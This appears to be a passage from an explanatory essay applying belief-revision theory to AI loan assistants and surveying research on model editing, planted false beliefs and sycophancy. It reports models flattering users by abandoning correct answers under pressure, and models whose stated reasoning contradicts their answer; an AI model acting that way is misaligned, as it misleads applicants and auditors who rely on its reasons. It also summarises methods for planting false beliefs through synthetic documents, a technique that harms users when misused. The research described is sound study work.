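| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | News that is compatible with its old claims removes none of them |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The revised claims do not contradict one another |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | A paraphrase of the news changes nothing |

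Two supplementary postulates cover news that arrives in parts. Together they imply that if the second piece of news is consistent with what the assistant believes after the first, it should end up with the same claims whether the news comes in one email or two.

Closure and Consistency are easy to apply to an assistant, as long as Closure concerns what the assistant is committed to and not what it has worked out. Extensionality is also reasonable to require, though the models that answered reworded logic questions differently would probably struggle to meet it. It covers only strict equivalents, such as "the payslip is a forgery" and "the payslip is not genuine", because a looser paraphrase can add information.

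Inclusion is harder to judge. When the news contradicts the old claims, as the forgery does, the two together imply every sentence, so Inclusion rules out nothing, not even the conclusion that Nora made the fake herself. It restricts the assistant only when the news is compatible with the old claims. For example, if the bureau reports that Nora applied to three other lenders this week, Inclusion stops the assistant from adding "you are in financial trouble", because that does not follow. This is a good rule for a letter that could ruin someone's reputation, but it is too strict for ordinary inquiry, in which people often infer the most likely explanation of what they have learned.

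Vacuity is harder to apply. Suppose the employer had reported only that some of its staff sold fake payslips this year. This is compatible with all seven claims, so Vacuity requires the assistant to keep them all and add the news. But the payslip is now much weaker evidence, and a careful lender would ask for a bank statement. A defender of Vacuity can reply that the assistant was also committed to the unstated assumption that nothing cast doubt on the payslip, which the news contradicts. This reply works, but someone has to list such assumptions before the postulate gives the right answer.

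### Choosing what to give up

Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2, so once the assistant accepts that the payslip is a forgery, it must give up claim 1, claim 2, or both. Either the check missed a forgery or the payslip never passed it, and logic alone does not settle which.

AGM's own method, partial meet contraction, makes the choice by listing the largest subsets of the old claims that no longer imply the unwanted one, picking the best of these with a "selection function", and keeping whatever the chosen subsets have in common. Nora's seven claims have two such subsets, one without claims 2 and 3 and the other without claims 1 and 3. If the selection function rates them equally, claims 1 and 2 both go.

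Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment and giving up the least entrenched first. The more useful a belief is for inquiry and deliberation, the more entrenched it is. Beliefs in natural laws should usually outlast beliefs in single facts, because laws explain more. For a lender, however, entrenchment should depend on the quality of the evidence. If the assistant applied Gärdenfors's ranking mechanically to Nora's case, it would keep claim 1, which covers every document, and give up claim 2, which covers one. This would be a mistake if the bank's log shows that her payslip passed. The assistant should then conclude that the check can fail, and the bank should review every other applicant whose payslip it accepted because of the check.

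In the formal theory, a claim q survives the removal of p if and only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. Here p is claim 3, that the payslip is genuine. Claim 2 survives because the log supports "the payslip is genuine or it passed the check" even if the payslip is fake. That statement and "the payslip is genuine or the check never passes a forgery" together are equivalent to claim 3, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker part. At least one of the two statements is therefore no more entrenched than claim 3. The first is more entrenched, so the second is not, and claim 1 does not survive.

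AGM theory takes the ranking as given. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, count this among the main obstacles to using the theory, since it offers little guidance on how to obtain a ranking from users, data or experts. They add that exact revision is generally co-NP-complete, which puts it in the same complexity class as confirming that a reason is sufficient.

The postulates also permit "amnesic" revision, which is much worse than a bad choice between claims 1 and 2. When an agent that revises this way learns something that contradicts its beliefs, it keeps the new information and forgets everything else. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, point out that this satisfies all the AGM postulates. The assistant could respond to the forgery by forgetting Nora's repayments, her payment record and the bank's lending rules, and still meet every requirement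 in the table. AGM's revision postulates protect old claims only when the new information contradicts none of them, even though people often describe AGM as a theory of minimal change.

### Must the assistant believe the news?

The success postulate requires the assistant to accept whatever it hears, which seems far too trusting when an anonymous caller says that Nora's payslip is a forgery. Several later theories drop the postulate. In semi-revision, the assistant adds the new claim and then restores consistency by giving up either that claim or some of its old ones, whichever has less epistemic value. Makinson's screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any new claim that conflicts with it. Selective revision can accept part of a message, so the assistant might believe that the caller knows Nora's employer without believing the accusation.

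Defenders of Success reply that the assistant has learned only that a caller *says* the payslip is a forgery, which it should certainly accept. This saves the postulate, but only because the postulate no longer covers the hard part, which is deciding how far to trust the caller. The reply does suggest a useful requirement for explanations. An assistant need not believe every correction, but it should record each one and be able to say why it rejected any of them.

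To revise its explanations appropriately, the assistant has to know where new evidence came from. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) object in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that experiments on changing what language models believe usually omit the source. A typical request supplies a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in" and the new answer "London", without a source, evidence or any surrounding conversation. Developers may want a model to accept any correction from them but resist false claims from users, and these experiments don't distinguish between the two situations.

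### Should withdrawn claims come back?

The most disputed AGM postulate concerns contraction. Recovery requires that if a system removes p and then adds it back, all its original beliefs return:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

This is often reasonable. If Nora's employer calls again to say that it confused her with someone else and that her payslip is genuine, the assistant should restore her income, the 30 percent figure and the approval.

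The encyclopedia's best-known counterexample to Recovery is about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that she had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells the reader that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. Later, the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

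The same thing could happen to Luis. Suppose the bureau reports that he missed payments in March and June, then says that the report was about another customer. The assistant withdraws the claim that he missed a payment in either month. A former lender then confirms that he missed at least one of the two, without saying which. Under recovery, the assistant must again believe that he missed both. When it first believed that Luis missed the March payment, it was also committed to "if he missed either payment, he missed March". AGM keeps that sentence after the withdrawal because it does not imply that he missed anything. Together with the lender's statement, however, it implies that he missed March.

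Recovery is difficult to replace. One weaker-looking postulate allows a belief to be given up only if it contributed in some way to implying the unwanted claim, but for belief sets this implies Recovery. An alternative called severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but has an absurd consequence. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these unrelated beliefs that she cannot give up without losing the other. The encyclopedia describes finding a plausible contraction without Recovery as an open problem for belief sets.

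In both examples, which beliefs should return depends on why the person held them. The belief about Nora's income was based on the payslip, so it returns when the payslip does. The belief about Luis's March payment was based on a report about somebody else, and the former lender's letter is no reason to rely on that report again.

### Which claims rest on which

AGM allows the assistant to keep claim 4, "Nora earns $5,000 a month", even after it learns that the payslip is forged, because someone who submits a fake payslip might still earn the amount on it. If the assistant keeps claim 4, it also keeps claim 6 and the approval. But keeping claim 4 is wrong, because only the payslip ever supported it.

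AGM can get the right result if the entrenchment ranking happens to make it give up claim 4 along with claim 3. But the belief set does not contain the information needed to construct such a ranking. Two loan assistants might both believe that Nora's payslip is genuine and that she earns $5,000, but one took her income from the payslip and the other from her tax return. Their belief sets are identical, yet only the first should withdraw the figure if the payslip turns out to be fake.

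A belief base can represent the difference. It contains only the beliefs the system holds independently, and the system keeps any other belief only as long as the base implies it. The first assistant's base contains "the payslip is genuine" and "if it is genuine, Nora earns $5,000". The second assistant's base contains "the payslip is genuine" and "Nora earns $5,000". When each assistant removes "the payslip is genuine", the first loses the income figure and the second keeps it. Recovery also fails for belief bases, as it should. The leftover sentence about Luis was never in the base, so it disappears along with the belief about March.

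In 1979, before AGM existed, Jon Doyle developed a truth maintenance system to record such dependencies. The program stores the inference behind each conclusion and uses these inferences to trace the effects of a change. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to the memory of AI agents, distinguishes two classic designs. A justification-based system like Doyle's changes a conclusion's status when its justification loses support. An assumption-based system, which Johan de Kleer introduced in 1986, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that would support it, so it can show what would hold under different assumptions.

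These systems suggest a requirement that AGM lacks. A conclusion may stand only while at least one of its reasons stands, and when an AI system withdraws the only reason it has stated, it must drop the conclusion or give another reason. This follows from Brandom's account of assertion, on which a speaker has to answer appropriate challenges. If the assistant repeats Nora's income figure after her file no longer contains any evidence for it, the assistant can't answer when asked how it knows.

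The assistant can drop a claim without denying it, so it should treat Nora's income as unknown, not low, and ask her for other evidence. If her file also contains a bank statement with regular deposits of $5,000, the assistant can approve the loan again on that basis, but it should not claim that the statement was the reason for its first approval.

One objection is that people forget why they believe most things, so they would have few beliefs left if they gave up every one they could no longer justify. The rival "coherence" approach accepts this objection and requires only that a belief fit with the others. That is reasonable for people, given the limits of memory, but a bank has little excuse for it, because it gives its reason in a letter and can tell from its files when that reason has failed.

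Recent experiments suggest that the demand matters in practice. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated long chats in which an AI agent verified software packages and other linked items, then had to decide which to publish. In between, a message might mention that someone had revoked a signing key. Every package that depended on the key now failed, but the message named only the key. An agent that remembered its earlier verdicts as separate facts, each true when recorded, published 62 percent of the items whose fault lay in something they depended on.

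Wang and colleagues then stored with each verdict the items it rested on, and treated a verdict as unsettled when any of those items had failed. The rate fell to 0.3 percent, and the method needed 37 percent fewer checks than verifying everything. Letting the ordinary agent see its entire memory lowered the rate only to 25 percent. The method depends on correctly recording the links between verdicts and items. When users mentioned the links in different sessions from the verdicts, the failure rate rose to between 9 and 22 percent.

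*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that keeps a similar record of what each claim in a conversation depends on. When someone retracts a premise, the program follows the recorded links and is guaranteed to find exactly the claims that depend on it. The guarantee covers only those links, which a language model has to extract from ordinary conversation. The test of *PACMI* avoids that step because the links in its benchmark are already annotated.

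If we ask the loan assistant to list its reasons, the list might be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) tested such lists with a model that turned 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from retracted papers, into a network of claims and summaries. For each item, the model named alternative sets of source statements, each supposedly enough on its own to support the item. Choudhary deleted some of the sources and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the rest.

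The lists were fairly reliable for narrow claims, such as that two names refer to the same thing. They correctly predicted whether the model would still reach the conclusion in 68 percent of cases after one kind of deletion and 85 percent after another. For whole summaries, they were right only about a third of the time. In every error, the list implied that the summary could stay, but the model no longer produced it. When the model gave separate sources for each sentence, accuracy rose to 100 and 88 percent. The first summary figure is based on only seven summaries, but the pattern held under further deletions and in a second subject area. A loan letter should therefore attach each reason to the claim it supports, rather than end with one list of documents for everything.

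Choudhary notes that the test shows what the model would still conclude, but not whether the remaining sources justify that conclusion. A model could fill in missing information from memory, as a loan assistant might by guessing a typical salary for Nora's job.

### Explaining by first removing the fact

Gärdenfors also used contraction to define explanation itself. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, summarise the idea. People ask for an explanation of something they know but did not expect, such as David's having the flu. To test a proposed explanation, contract the listener's beliefs so that they no longer include the flu, then see whether the explanation would have made it more likely. X explains E for a listener if two conditions hold:

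- Pr⁻(E | X) > Pr⁻(E), where Pr⁻ gives the listener's probabilities after removing E.
- Pr(X) < 1, so the listener does not already know X.

"David was playing with Sara, who also has the flu" meets both conditions. Chajewska and Halpern measure explanatory power by the ratio of the two probabilities in the first condition. If Dana would have put her chance of refusal at 30 percent, and learning the bank's 40 percent limit would have raised it to 90 percent, the limit has an explanatory power of 3.

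On this account, a good explanation depends on what the listener knows. Dana knows her own repayments but perhaps not the limit, so her letter should state the limit. A loan officer who knows the limit but has never seen Dana's file needs to hear about her repayments. The two explanations differ but don't conflict. New information can also make an explanation redundant, since repeating the limit to Dana after she has learned it explains nothing further.

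The definition allows some bad explanations. "We refused your loan, and a coin landed heads" meets both conditions if Dana hasn't heard about the coin, and it has the greatest possible power because it contains the refusal. Under the definition, a symptom can also explain the disease that caused it, because learning of the symptom makes the disease more likely. Gärdenfors accepted that such explanations are not causal and gave a separate definition of causal explanations, but Chajewska and Halpern argue that this second definition leaves the other problems unsolved.

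They also distinguish explaining a fact from explaining a belief. Wet grass can explain why someone believes that it rained, but it does not explain the rain. Similarly, the payslip explained why the bank believed that Nora earned $5,000, whereas a promotion might explain why she earned it. An auditor tracing the effects of the forgery needs an explanation of the belief. If a letter reads "your income is high because you were promoted", the auditor still has to ask what evidence the assistant based this on.

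### One correction after another

A loan file can change many times, and AGM puts few constraints on sequences of changes. Jin and Thielscher repeat a familiar example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. An observer first thinks a strange animal is a bird, then sees that it is red, and later hears from an expert that it is not a bird. The observer should surely still believe that it is red. But under "natural revision", a method that changes the ranking of possibilities as little as it can, the observer loses that belief after hearing from the expert. Similarly, if the bureau's report arrived after Nora's payslip, news of the forgery could make the system stop believing that she has a clean payment record.

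Darwiche and Pearl proposed four postulates for repeated revision:

- If the later news implies the earlier news, the result is the same as if only the later news had come.
- The same holds if the later news contradicts the earlier news.
- If the later news alone would have led the system to believe the earlier news, the system believes it after hearing both.
- If the later news alone would not have led the system to reject the earlier news, the system does not reject it after hearing both.

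The second postulate rules out amnesic revision but has an odd effect on messages with several parts. Suppose the assistant reads "Nora has savings and a guarantor" and then "Nora has no guarantor". The second message contradicts the first, so the assistant must believe only what it would have believed after reading the second message alone, which includes nothing about her savings. If the two claims had come in separate messages, it could have kept its belief about the savings. Splitting each message into its smallest claims avoids the problem.

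All four postulates are compatible with natural revision, so they allow an agent to lose the belief that the animal is red. Jin and Thielscher add a postulate of independence to rule out such losses. They also reject the opposite extreme, which ranks every possibility that fits the latest report above every one that does not, because it suits only an agent with complete confidence in each new report.

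### A corrected file and a changed life

New information can show that an earlier belief was wrong or that the world has since changed. Researchers usually call changing beliefs in the first case revision and in the second case update. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a table that held either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who learns that it held a book can conclude that there was no magazine. But if they learn instead that a visitor has since put a book on the table, they can't conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each sentence, so that a new fact about Tuesday doesn't change the old facts about Monday.

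Dana's repayments could fall from $1,800 to $1,200 in two ways. If the credit bureau finds that the car loan was never hers, Monday's letter was wrong, and the bank should reconsider the refusal. If the loan was hers and she pays it off on Tuesday, the letter is still right about Monday, and she can apply again. An assistant that mistook the second case for the first would apologise for an error it never made, and might start to distrust the bureau. Mistaking the first for the second would be worse for Dana, because an incorrect refusal would stay on her record.

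*TRACE* (2026) gives a similar example for groups of AI agents that share memories. If a traveller changes destination, a recommendation for the old destination is no longer fit to use, although it may have been correct when an agent made it. A later chat about train travel does not affect the itinerary. The system uses a language model to propose which old statements a new fact might affect, then a model to check each proposal against the original observations. It is not guaranteed to find every affected statement. For loan letters, putting a date on each claim would settle many of these cases.

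### What happens when language models change their minds

Some of the earliest work connecting belief revision to language models concerned model editing, which changes a model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a question. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems with model editing, several of which come from philosophy. For example, if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both have some other nationality. Other problems are specific to language models. Training on a fixed body of text never required the model to revise its beliefs, so a little more of the same training may not teach it to. The model may also represent the beliefs of many authors, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes.

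To find out how far edits spread, Hase and colleagues generated text about an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. The text covered 100,000 facts, some of which made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They trained a small language model on the text from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text as a standard of rational belief. Then they edited single facts and compared the two models.

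The language model nearly always learned the edited fact. In one case, Hase and colleagues changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model kept the old occupation. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer 1 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent before the edits. It also failed to assign coherent probabilities to a sentence and its negation, both before and after the edits. The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues tried one editing method, so they leave open whether larger models would do better.

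In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, believed false claims they had planted in it. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Claims planted by editing the parameters directly again carried over poorly to related questions. Training on tens of thousands of invented documents worked much better, and the false temperature affected the model's code for a smart oven and its estimates of a bakery's equipment budget. The model defended most such beliefs in debate, but its answers could conflict when the claim was wildly implausible. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

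A loan assistant usually gets new information in a prompt. When a prompt planted a false claim, the model used it in its work but often gave it up when challenged. It may have been right to do so, since it had learned otherwise in training. New information about Nora's payslip doesn't conflict with anything a model learned in training, so we can infer little from these results about whether the assistant would hold on to it.

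Models may handle added support better than removed support. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) asked small models a logic question, changed one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B answered every question correctly when the change added support for the conclusion. When the change removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion, the model got every question wrong. Dhanda calls keeping an outdated answer inertia, and unnecessary changes over-flips. The smallest model answered "uncertain" to every question after the change, so it never over-flipped, but its inertia rate was 40 percent. The main test had only 30 questions, and models this small are far weaker than any that a bank would probably use. But the pattern matches the danger in Nora's case, where the approval stays in place after the payslip no longer supports it.

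In a larger test, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that every model, on average, became more confident in a hypothesis after supporting evidence and less confident after refuting evidence, though by very different amounts. These differences are not necessarily a fault because, as Hase and colleagues point out, two people with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same observation.

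A model whose explanation contradicts its answer is harder to excuse. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models a conclusion that normally holds, then evidence against it. Several models correctly wrote that the evidence weakened the conclusion, but still affirmed in the same response that the conclusion followed. A loan assistant that did this could write that the forged payslip undermines Nora's application and still approve the loan. An auditor who read only the stated reason would think that the assistant had taken the forgery into account.

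## Telling evidence from pressure when an answer changes

Suppose the assistant refuses Dana a loan and she replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistant apologises, writes that her debt is moderate after all, and approves the loan. In another conversation, she attaches a letter from the credit bureau saying that the car loan belongs to someone else, and the assistant sends the same apology and approval. Only the letter is a reason to change the answer, but an auditor who counted changed answers would score both conversations the same.

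Sycophancy is a model's excessive readiness to agree with its user. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), merely asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4 to 11 percent of their answers, and false counterclaims led them to change 15 to 34 percent. An apologetic reply does not reliably mean that the model changed its answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified 32,340 replies to challenges and found that models validated the user in 85.1 percent of them but kept their original claim in 65.0 percent.

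### What a count of changed answers misses

Some published tests count changes in a model's answers. In its debate setting, SYCON Bench (2025) assigns a model a position, repeats the same disagreement for five rounds and records each change of side as a flip. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) applied SYCON Bench's judge and counting rule to 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence partway through, so a change could be the right response. Its example is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant should say at first that nobody has shown intent, and should stop saying so once it sees a verified message in which the colleague admits it.

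The rule recorded a flip in 25 of the 55 conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge, a language model whose scores they had compared with human ratings, passed 14 of these as correct updates and failed the other 11 for faults unrelated to the flip. It also failed 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip because the assistant had gone along with the user throughout.

These figures come from a single assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The scenarios assigned it no starting position, so Pulipaka and colleagues used its first answer, and they applied SYCON Bench's judge to conversations it was not built for. They also designed the scenarios to call for updating, so 25 out of 55 does not estimate how often flip counts are wrong in ordinary use. But a more accurate judge would not solve the problem, because a rule that records only whether a position changed gives the same label to a correct update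 and to giving in to pressure.

Pulipaka and colleagues found a similar fault in SycEval, which counts any change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. With one grader, it flagged 40 of 400 exchanges about mathematics and medicine. They read the 20 flagged exchanges that their own judge had passed. Nine were valid corrections, and in the other 11 the assistant had kept its correct answer in different words.

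### Training a model not to yield

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) define the two kinds of change by whether the model was right at first and what it then hears:

- *Unsupported yielding*: the model answers correctly on its own, then abandons the answer when the user objects without offering new information.
- *Rational updating*: the model answers incorrectly on its own, then corrects itself when it receives relevant evidence.

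Each rate is a share of the questions on which that kind of change was possible. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and drops 30 of those answers under pressure has a yielding rate of 50 percent.

Ma and colleagues asked four small open models questions from four datasets. After the first answer, they sent a message of pressure ("I think the answer is [wrong answer]. Are you sure?"), a reference note containing the evidence, or the same note introduced with "I think", as if it were the user's own view.

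| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates on a reference note | Updates on the same note as the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

They then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies to teach it to keep correct answers under pressure. For the two Llama models and Gemma, yielding fell on all four datasets, but in 9 of those 12 cases at least one of the updating rates fell too. Updating fell most for Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking dataset, by 53.7 percentage points for reference notes and 48.9 points for notes in the user's voice, while yielding fell by 32.9 points. In three of the nine cases, the loss in updating was 3 points or less. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more after it on every dataset.

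Training on both behaviours together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. A bank that trained its assistant to keep its answer when applicants protest might therefore get one that also ignores the bureau's letter.

The trade-off can be avoided. On questions about obscure people and things, the training against pressure made Llama 3.1 yield 41.9 points less and update on evidence about 10 points more. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method that, without any training, weakens a model's attention to words that express pressure and strengthens its attention to words that carry information. Across five models, it reduced pressure-following by 18.8 points compared with the best rival method. It also raised updating by 5.5 points in conversations with both a false claim from the user and information that called for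 a change.

Larger models may also be better at both resisting pressure and updating on good evidence. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight current models to prioritise accuracy, the models gave in to pressure in 5 percent of test conversations on average, down from 33 percent. Their judge never recorded a failure to update on good evidence, with or without the instruction. This is encouraging, though the evidence in those scenarios may have been too plain to miss.

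Telling a model to resist pressure can also make it overcorrect. When Guo and Cui (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B this instruction in *BeliefScope*, its probability estimates moved less, on balance, in the direction the user wanted. But total movement increased, because some estimates now shifted the opposite way. A loan assistant that overcorrected like this would become more confident in a refusal because the applicant had complained about it.

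### A shared mechanism

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model that defers to a user is doing much the same thing as a model that learns from a document in its prompt, except that it gives a weak source too much weight. This would explain why resisting pressure interferes with learning from evidence.

In one study, four frontier models received multiple-choice questions they had previously answered correctly, with an added claim in favour of a wrong answer. They adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often when the source's stated record of accuracy was better. It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. If the models had mainly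 been trying to please the user, they should have been more candid when only the grader would see the answer.

The same link appears when models are compared on both correct and false suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the source was described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 accepted at most about 54 percent of the correct ones, even from sources described as trustworthy. A ranking based only on deference to users would not show how many good corrections a model rejects.

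To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B:

1. They collected 512 examples from each model in which it gave in to a user's unsupported claim or expression of doubt.
2. For each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, they estimated how much setting the weight to zero would discourage those replies. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers.
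3. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, out of several billion.
4. They tested the altered model on new questions, on general tasks, and on claims from reliable sources, which had played no part in the selection.

The altered models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on general tasks. But they accepted fewer claims from experts, reference works and tools, even when those claims would have corrected a mistake.

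Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using examples of updating from reliable sources, with no user opinions in them. About a third of the 1,000 weights matched the original selection. A selection based on a factual retrieval task shared far fewer, so the overlap is unlikely to come from answering questions in general. But repeating the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy recovered 70 to 85 percent of the weights. The mechanisms for sycophancy and for updating from reliable sources therefore seem to overlap only in part, so it may be possible to train one without damaging the other.

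This part covers only two small models, because it requires access to the weights. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism supports other kinds of sycophancy, such as inflated praise for a user's work. They deliberately leave open how much a user's word should count.

### When the objection is itself evidence

Bayes' rule answers that question for simple cases. Suppose the assistant's credence that Dana's debt is high, estimated from how readily it assents to the claim, is 0.9. Dana objects. Suppose also that applicants like her are right 60 percent of the time, in the sense that they object to 60 percent of false claims about their debt and 40 percent of true ones. The assistant's new credence should be

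(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

So the objection is evidence, and the assistant should be slightly less sure than before. But it shouldn't reverse its answer, because its credence would fall below 0.5 only if Dana belonged to a group that is right more than 90 percent of the time.

The assistant's initial credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The objection multiplies these odds by 0.4/0.6, giving 6 to 1. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the objection if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An applicant who would protest against any refusal is equally likely to object whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the credence should stay at 0.9, however upset she sounds.

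Repetition adds little for the same reason. Six independent objectors of Dana's reliability would reduce the odds to 9 × (2/3)⁶, or about 0.79 to 1, which is a credence of 0.44 and enough to change the answer. If Dana makes the same objection six times, it counts roughly once, since she would probably repeat it whether or not it was true. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports a pattern that partly fits this. When a user kept repeating an answer, eight models adopted it 15.0 percent of the time, and adding fallacious arguments or emotional appeals made them slightly less likely to. Of the adoptions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84.0 percent first appeared immediately after the first push. A listener who learned only from the first assertion would behave this way, but the result could also mean that the models dropped their weakest answers immediately.

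The arithmetic also shows a problem with the definition of unsupported yielding. If the assistant's credence had been only 0.55, Dana's objection would lower it to about 0.45, and changing its answer would be reasonable even if the original was correct. Ma and colleagues' models initially answered only about half of the questions correctly, and the pressure message named a rival answer, so some of what was counted as yielding may have been sensible doubt. Checking this would require knowing how confident the model was in each answer. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes as a test that a model, however deferential overall, should not give in more often when it is confident than when it is unsure.

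With a credence of 0.55, the mistake would be in the first letter. An assistant that thinks a claim is barely more likely to be true than false shouldn't write "Your debt is high" without a "probably".

### Tests that need no correct answer

Many questions that people argue about with a chatbot have no answer key, so several tests compare a model only with itself.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) treat a user's opinion as evidence. They asked models for the probability of an outcome using three versions of the prompt: one without anyone's opinion, one in which a named person believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user said "I believe" the same thing. If an opinion moves a model only because it is informative, the named person's opinion should move it about as much as the user's. All six models moved further when the opinion was the user's. The extra movement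 was small for Claude Haiku 4.5 but accounted for the whole shift for Llama 3.2 1B.

This comparison suits the tasks in the study, such as judging whether an act is moral or predicting how a negotiation will end. It would be a less fair test of a loan assistant, because Dana knows better than a stranger whether she took out a car loan.

Atwell and colleagues also used each model's own estimates to calculate the probability it should reach under Bayes' rule. Deferring to the user sometimes brought a model closer to that probability, because it had been updating too little on the evidence. They regard the model in such cases as right for the wrong reason.

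Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian coherence coefficient (BCC), which applies the idea to many pieces of evidence at once. For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compare two quantities:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

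BCC = the correlation between the expected and observed updates

All the probabilities come from the model itself. In one example, the two competing claims are that the speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare and that it is Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers". The expected update depends on how much more likely this sentence is, according to the model, to come from someone who favours Austen than from someone who favours Shakespeare. The observed update is how far the model's odds between the two writers shift when it is given the sentence.

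The expected update from Dana's objection is the natural logarithm of 0.4/0.6, about −0.41. Moving from 0.9 to 0.86 would match it. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 would be a change of about −3.58, almost nine times as large as the assistant's own view of applicants justifies.

Imran and colleagues tested models from five families on 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation. Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 between the BCC and the logarithm of parameter count. GPT-2 with 0.14 billion parameters scored 0.477, and Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion scored 0.743.

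A correlation ignores the overall size of the updates, so a model that always moved one tenth as far as it should would get a perfect score. Imran and colleagues measured the size separately and found that every model moved too little. Those in their main table moved roughly 30 to 48 percent as far as expected. They tested no model trained as an assistant. Since training on human ratings is a suspected cause of sycophancy, we can infer little from the trend with model size about how a large assistant would respond to Dana.

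*Martingale Score* (2025) tests for stubbornness, on the principle that the direction in which a belief will move should not be predictable from the belief alone. An assistant is not learning from an applicant's file if it leans towards refusal and reliably becomes more certain as it reads on, whatever the file contains.

In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) examine whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as a conversation grows longer. A model that is bad at a task can look inconsistent on ordinary questions, so they designed multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Greater model size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures. The finding about size need not conflict with Imran and colleagues' trend, because changing a belief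 in proportion to evidence and holding a belief steady are different skills.

A model with bad assumptions can still pass this kind of test. If it assumed that users were right 99 percent of the time, it could reverse its answer at every objection and still obey Bayes' rule. Accordingly, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes the BCC, which it applies to games, as a measure of self-consistency.

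### What the new explanation must cite

An auditor who has only one changed letter, rather than hundreds of updates to correlate, needs a rule for judging it. The rule that fits these results is that **the new explanation must cite something new that would have moved the earlier assessment far enough to justify the change**. It doesn't matter who raised the point, how politely they raised it, or whether the new answer turns out to be true. Shapira and colleagues likewise judge an update by the support available at the time, because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can be right by luck.

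| What Dana sends | What is new | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Almost nothing | Check its work, and keep the refusal unless it finds a mistake |
| "My debt isn't high." | Her word | Become slightly less confident and ask for documents |
| "$1,200 is 30 percent of $4,000, not 45." | An argument | Correct the figure and reconsider |
| The bureau's letter about the car loan | A fact from a reliable source | Withdraw the reason and reconsider |

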